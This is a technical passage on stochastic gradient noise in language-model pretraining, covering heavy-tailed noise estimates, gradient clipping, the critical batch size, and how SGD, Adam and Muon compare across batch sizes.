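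Hübler, Pethick and Sra (2026), in *Free Heavy-Tailed Lunch for Muon*, inferred a tail index of about 1.5 by comparing optimizers, without measuring the tails. They trained the 70-million-parameter Pythia model on 1.4 billion tokens of educational web text, in batches of 512 sequences of 2,048 tokens. The optimizers differ in a number $r$. At $r=1$, each update moves a weight matrix only along the strongest singular direction of the averaged gradient. At $r=2$, the update is the averaged gradient scaled to a fixed length. At $r=\infty$, it is Muon's update, which treats all singular directions equally. If the noise has tail index $p$, they predict that performance improves until $r$ reaches about $p/(p-1)$ and may then level off or decline.

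| $r$ | Final perplexity (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 88.9 |
| 2 | 40.2 |
| 3 | 34.5 |
| 4 | 33.5 |
| 8 | 33.0 |
| $\infty$ (Muon) | 33.3 |

The curve flattens at about $r=3$, which corresponds to $p=1.5$. If the noise had finite variance, $p$ would be 2 and the curve would flatten at $r=2$. But the best choice of $r$ also depends on the shape of the loss surface, and treating singular directions equally could help even without noise. Similarly, Frederik Kunstner and colleagues (2023) found that Adam's advantage over SGD on language models persists in full-batch training and grows as the noise vanishes. The estimate of 1.5 is therefore weak evidence about the noise.

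Measuring the noise at several batch sizes would be a more direct test. Increasing the batch size from one sequence to 512 shrinks noise with finite variance by a factor of $\sqrt{512}\approx 23$, but shrinks noise with tail index 1.5 by a factor of only $512^{1/3}=8$.

Rare words can make the noise far from Gaussian, as the rare feature did in the earlier example. Suppose one in a million training tokens is a particular rare word, and each occurrence gives a certain weight a gradient of $+1$ or $-1$ at random. Even with batches of 262,144 tokens, the size Yu and colleagues used, the noise in that weight's gradient has an excess kurtosis of about 3.8.

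Rare tokens also affect the diffusion approximation for Adam, which assumes that random fluctuations in $v$ average out. With $\beta_2=0.999$, the $v$ of this weight fluctuates by about 5 percent of its mean. Language models are often trained with $\beta_2=0.95$, which averages over only about 20 steps and raises the fluctuation to about 39 percent.

### Gradient clipping

Many language-model runs *clip* the gradient, replacing $g$ with

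$$\operatorname{clip}(g) = g\cdot\min\!\Big(1,\;\frac{c}{|g|}\Big),$$

so that its length never exceeds $c$. This guarantees finite moments, one of the assumptions in the derivation of the Fokker–Planck equation. But it also changes the equation. In the master equation $\operatorname{clip}(g)$ takes the place of $g$, so the drift becomes the average of $-\operatorname{clip}(g)$ instead of $-\nabla L$, and $\Sigma$ becomes the covariance of the clipped gradient.

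Clipping can reverse the direction of the drift. Suppose a model has one weight, whose gradient is 11 on one batch in ten and $-1$ on the others. The mean is 0.2 and the variance is 13. Clipping at $c=1$ reduces the variance to 0.36, but the mean becomes $-0.8$, so the average step goes uphill. Kornilov, Zmushko and colleagues (2025), in *Sign Operator for Coping with Heavy-Tailed Noise*, note that the best clipping level depends on the step number and on properties of both the loss and the noise. They propose using only the sign of each gradient entry, which needs no clipping level. The sign has a similar bias, however, and in this example it gives the same average step as clipping.

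Gradient clipping may guard against steps that are too large for the curvature more than against noise. In *Is your batch size the problem?*, Srećković, Geiping and Orvieto (2025) trained a 160-million-parameter model on the text dataset SlimPajama, using SGD with momentum and clipping gradients to a length of 1. With batches of 64 sequences, SGD did equally well without clipping. With batches of 1,024, it clipped gradients more often, and training diverged without clipping. If clipping mainly removed extreme noise, small batches would need it most, because their gradients are noisier. The large batches needed it more, which suggests that it limits the steps produced by the larger learning rates used with them.

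### Noise that grows as the weights move

The Fokker–Planck equation allows the noise covariance to vary with the parameters, but most of its explicit solutions assume a constant covariance near a minimum. In *Why Does Adaptive Batching Help LLM Pretraining?*, Fazla, Upadhyay and colleagues (2026) tested how the noise changes with distance from the initial weights $\theta_0$. They moved the weights of three OLMo2 language models away from $\theta_0$ in random directions, without training, and measured the total noise variance on C4 text with batches of four sequences of 2,048 tokens. They fitted $b^2|\theta-\theta_0|^a+G^2$ to the measurements. The last column below follows from their fitted values.

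| Parameters | Exponent $a$ | Distance at which the variance has doubled |
|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 0.98 | 230 |
| 600 million | 1.38 | 430 |
| 1 billion | 1.49 | 530 |

The variance grew with distance in all three models, but more slowly than the square of the distance, the rate some earlier theory assumes. However, a random direction differs from the path of a training run, which moves toward weights that predict text well. Fazla and colleagues doubled the perturbation of the output layer, whose weights change most in training, but this corrects only part of the difference. Sahin and colleagues report noise consistent with growth as the square of the distance when fine-tuning language models with LoRA, which trains only small added matrices.

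Yu and colleagues found that the size of the noise in their GPT-style model was proportional to the size of the gradient in every layer, at the start of training and after 4,000 steps. They estimated the noise by combining gradients from successive training steps. The weights move between those steps, so some of what they counted as noise may be real change in the gradient.

Near a minimum, the gradient is proportional to the distance from the minimum. Noise proportional to the gradient therefore acts like noise in the curvature and lowers SGD's stability limit, by half when the noise is as large as the gradient.

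The noise is also stronger in some directions than in others within each weight matrix. For the Pythia model, Hübler and colleagues divided the sum of the noise matrix's singular values by the square root of the sum of their squares. This ratio is 1 if the noise has only one singular direction and about 22.5 if it is equally strong in all of them. The measured ratios were far below 22.5, and lower at initialization than at the end of training. So the isotropic noise that the Gibbs density requires is as unrealistic here as in image classifiers.

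### One pass over the data

Pretraining mostly goes through its data once, which makes the assumption of independent batches more plausible. The negative correlations that shuffling causes in image classifiers come from returning to the same examples in every epoch. If each batch is new text from the same source, the error in its gradient, relative to the gradient of the average loss over all such text, is independent of earlier errors, and the master equation holds at each step.

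Stationarity is a much worse assumption. Runs with a fixed budget of tokens or money often end while longer training would still lower the loss. In experiments by Srećković and colleagues, SGD improved substantially with more steps, in runs of up to 160,000 steps. The learning rate also changes during training. Hübler and colleagues, for example, raised it for the first 5 percent of training and lowered it for the last 20 percent.

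The Fokker–Planck equation can handle a changing learning rate, but its solution then has no fixed density to settle into. In steep directions, the variance adjusts within a few steps and falls with the learning rate. In flat directions, it adjusts too slowly to do so. If the learning rate of SGD falls linearly from $\eta_0$ to zero over $K$ steps, the initial variance along a direction of curvature $h$ is multiplied by $e^{-h\eta_0K}$. With $\eta_0=0.1$ and $K=10{,}000$, directions with curvature well below 0.001 keep almost all of their initial variance.

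### The gradient noise scale and the critical batch size

How much the noise matters depends on its size relative to the gradient. Sam McCandlish and colleagues (2018) measured this with the *gradient noise scale*,

$$B_{\text{noise}} = \frac{\operatorname{Tr}\Sigma_1}{|\nabla L|^2},$$

where $\Sigma_1$ is the noise covariance of a single example. At a batch size of $B_{\text{noise}}$, the total noise variance equals the squared length of the gradient.

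We can see what it predicts by expanding the loss to second order. After one SGD step with batch size $B$, the loss has fallen on average by

$$\eta|\nabla L|^2 - \frac{\eta^2}{2}\Big(\nabla L^\top H\,\nabla L + \frac{\operatorname{Tr}(H\Sigma_1)}{B}\Big).$$

With the best learning rate for each batch size, the fall is a fraction $1/(1+B_{\text{crit}}/B)$ of what the full gradient would achieve, where

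$$B_{\text{crit}} = \frac{\operatorname{Tr}(H\Sigma_1)}{\nabla L^\top H\,\nabla L}.$$

If the curvature is the same in every direction, $B_{\text{crit}}$ equals the gradient noise scale. The number of steps to reach a given loss is proportional to $1+B_{\text{crit}}/B$, and the number of examples is proportional to $B+B_{\text{crit}}$. For $B_{\text{crit}}=1{,}000$ sequences this gives:

| Batch size | Steps, relative to the minimum | Examples, relative to the minimum |
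|---|---|---|
| 100 | 11 | 1.1 |
| 1,000 | 2 | 2 |
| 10,000 | 1.1 | 11 |

When the batch size is below the *critical batch size* $B_{\text{crit}}$, doubling it nearly halves the number of training steps and uses little extra data, but beyond that point doubling it mostly wastes data.

In the straight-line example, the noise scale is 1.13 and $B_{\text{crit}}$ is 1.07 at the starting point. At the best fit, both are infinite because the gradient is zero. The critical batch size therefore tends to rise as the gradient shrinks. This is one reason to enlarge the batch during training, as GPT-3's developers did in the first phase of pretraining. Fazla and colleagues instead enlarged the batch as the weights moved away from initialization. For models of up to 1 billion parameters, this gave a lower validation loss than small or large fixed batches did on the same number of tokens, and it took less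 than a tenth as many steps as the small-batch run.

The gradient noise scale can be far from the true critical batch size. Suppose the gradient has length 1 and lies along a direction of curvature 1, while the noise has total variance 1,000 in directions of curvature 0.01. The noise scale is 1,000, but the critical batch size is 10, because noise in flat directions hardly raises the loss. According to Fazla and colleagues, William Merrill and colleagues (2026) found the noise scale unreliable in practice. They measure the critical batch size directly, by branching extra training runs from the main one at several stages.

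At batch size $B$, the noise-to-signal ratio in Li, Malladi and Arora's condition is $B_{\text{noise}}/B$, so in networks with normalization layers SGD must depart noticeably from its diffusion once the batch size exceeds the noise scale $B_{\text{noise}}$. If the noise scale is close to the critical batch size, the largest batch that still uses data efficiently is also about the largest for which the diffusion can be accurate.

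### Batch size and the gap between SGD and Adam

Srećković and colleagues found that the critical batch size depends on the optimizer. They tuned both SGD with momentum and Adam, and trained with each on the same 1.3 billion tokens, in sequences of 512. Adam reached similar perplexity with batches of 64, 256 and 1,024 sequences. SGD matched Adam at the smallest batch size but did increasingly worse than Adam at the larger ones.

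In longer runs with small batches, SGD outperformed Adam for a 410-million-parameter model (batches of eight sequences of 2,048 tokens, 500,000 steps) and a 1-billion-parameter model (16 sequences of 1,024 tokens, 850,000 steps). Srećković and colleagues concluded that SGD's critical batch size is close to one sequence, because larger batches don't increase its progress per step.

The proposed explanation for the gap comes from the SDEs. SGD's drift is $-\nabla L$ at every batch size, so early progress depends only on the number of steps. The drift of SignSGD, a simple stand-in for Adam, grows as $\sqrt B$ until the gradient exceeds the noise. This fits the earlier regression result that SignSGD's scaling rule works up to much larger batches than SGD's. But the explanation uses only the average step, which is the same in the discrete update. The agreement supports the drift formula without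 testing whether the parameters follow a diffusion.

The noise alone can't explain why SGD fails to benefit from large batches. Larger batches reduce the noise, which would normally allow a higher learning rate, so something else must prevent the increase. Large-batch SGD diverges without clipping, which suggests that curvature limits the learning rate. In another experiment, Srećković and colleagues combined the length of SGD's large-batch updates with the direction of Adam's, and the result performed close to Adam. The reverse combination did about as badly as SGD, so SGD's main problem was the direction of its steps.

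### Does noise change where a run goes?

Even if the noise slows training, it may have little effect on the function the network learns. Nikhil Vyas and colleagues (2023) compared batch sizes in single-pass training on image and language data. Small batches did not improve generalization, although they do when training repeats its data. Their only benefit was that each step took less computation. Vyas and colleagues proposed that SGD takes noisy steps along the path that noise-free gradient descent would follow.

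If this is right, the density of runs is tightly concentrated around a single path. The Fokker–Planck equation could still describe how far runs spread around that path, but gradient flow, or a version corrected for finite steps, would predict most of what matters. There would then be little in pretraining for theories of escape from sharp minima to explain.

Batch size affects which optimizer works best. *The Best Optimizer Depends on Batch Size* tuned five optimizers separately at each batch size on the same 1.7 billion tokens, including SOAP and Shampoo, which like Muon rescale the gradient of a whole weight matrix. SOAP had the lowest loss for batches of 128,000 to 1 million tokens, by up to 0.012. At 2 million tokens, Shampoo had the lowest loss, 0.021 below SOAP's. In the paper's quadratic model, strong rescaling speeds up early progress but amplifies gradient noise, so it helps only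 when batches are large. The differences are small, but they show that noise affects the loss even after careful tuning.

### Direct tests of the diffusion

The most direct test on a language model remains Ignashin and colleagues' comparison of predicted and measured variances, which used a poorly trained model with 6.6 million parameters. The tests of scaling rules for Adam and Muon used larger models, such as one with 160 million parameters, but compared only final losses.

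SVAG, which amplifies gradient noise, would be a better test for Adam. Its mildest form ($l=2$) needs eight times as many batch gradients as ordinary training, which is feasible for a 124-million-parameter model. But the SVAG runs that stayed close to Adam were for an image classifier trained on CIFAR-10, and nobody appears to have published a comparable test on a language model of that size.

Frontier models such as Kimi K2 and DeepSeek V4, which Hübler and colleagues name as models trained with Muon, have around a trillion parameters. Ignashin and colleagues' model is about 150,000 times smaller, and the largest OLMo2 model in the noise measurements is about 1,000 times smaller. Yu and colleagues also trained on much less text, about 2.6 billion tokens, whereas *A Scalable Measure of Loss Landscape Curvature* examines a model pretrained on 4 trillion. Results from small models may not carry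 over, because the noise changes with model size. The exponent with which the noise grows away from initialization rose from 0.98 at 100 million parameters to 1.49 at 1 billion, and nobody knows its value at a trillion.
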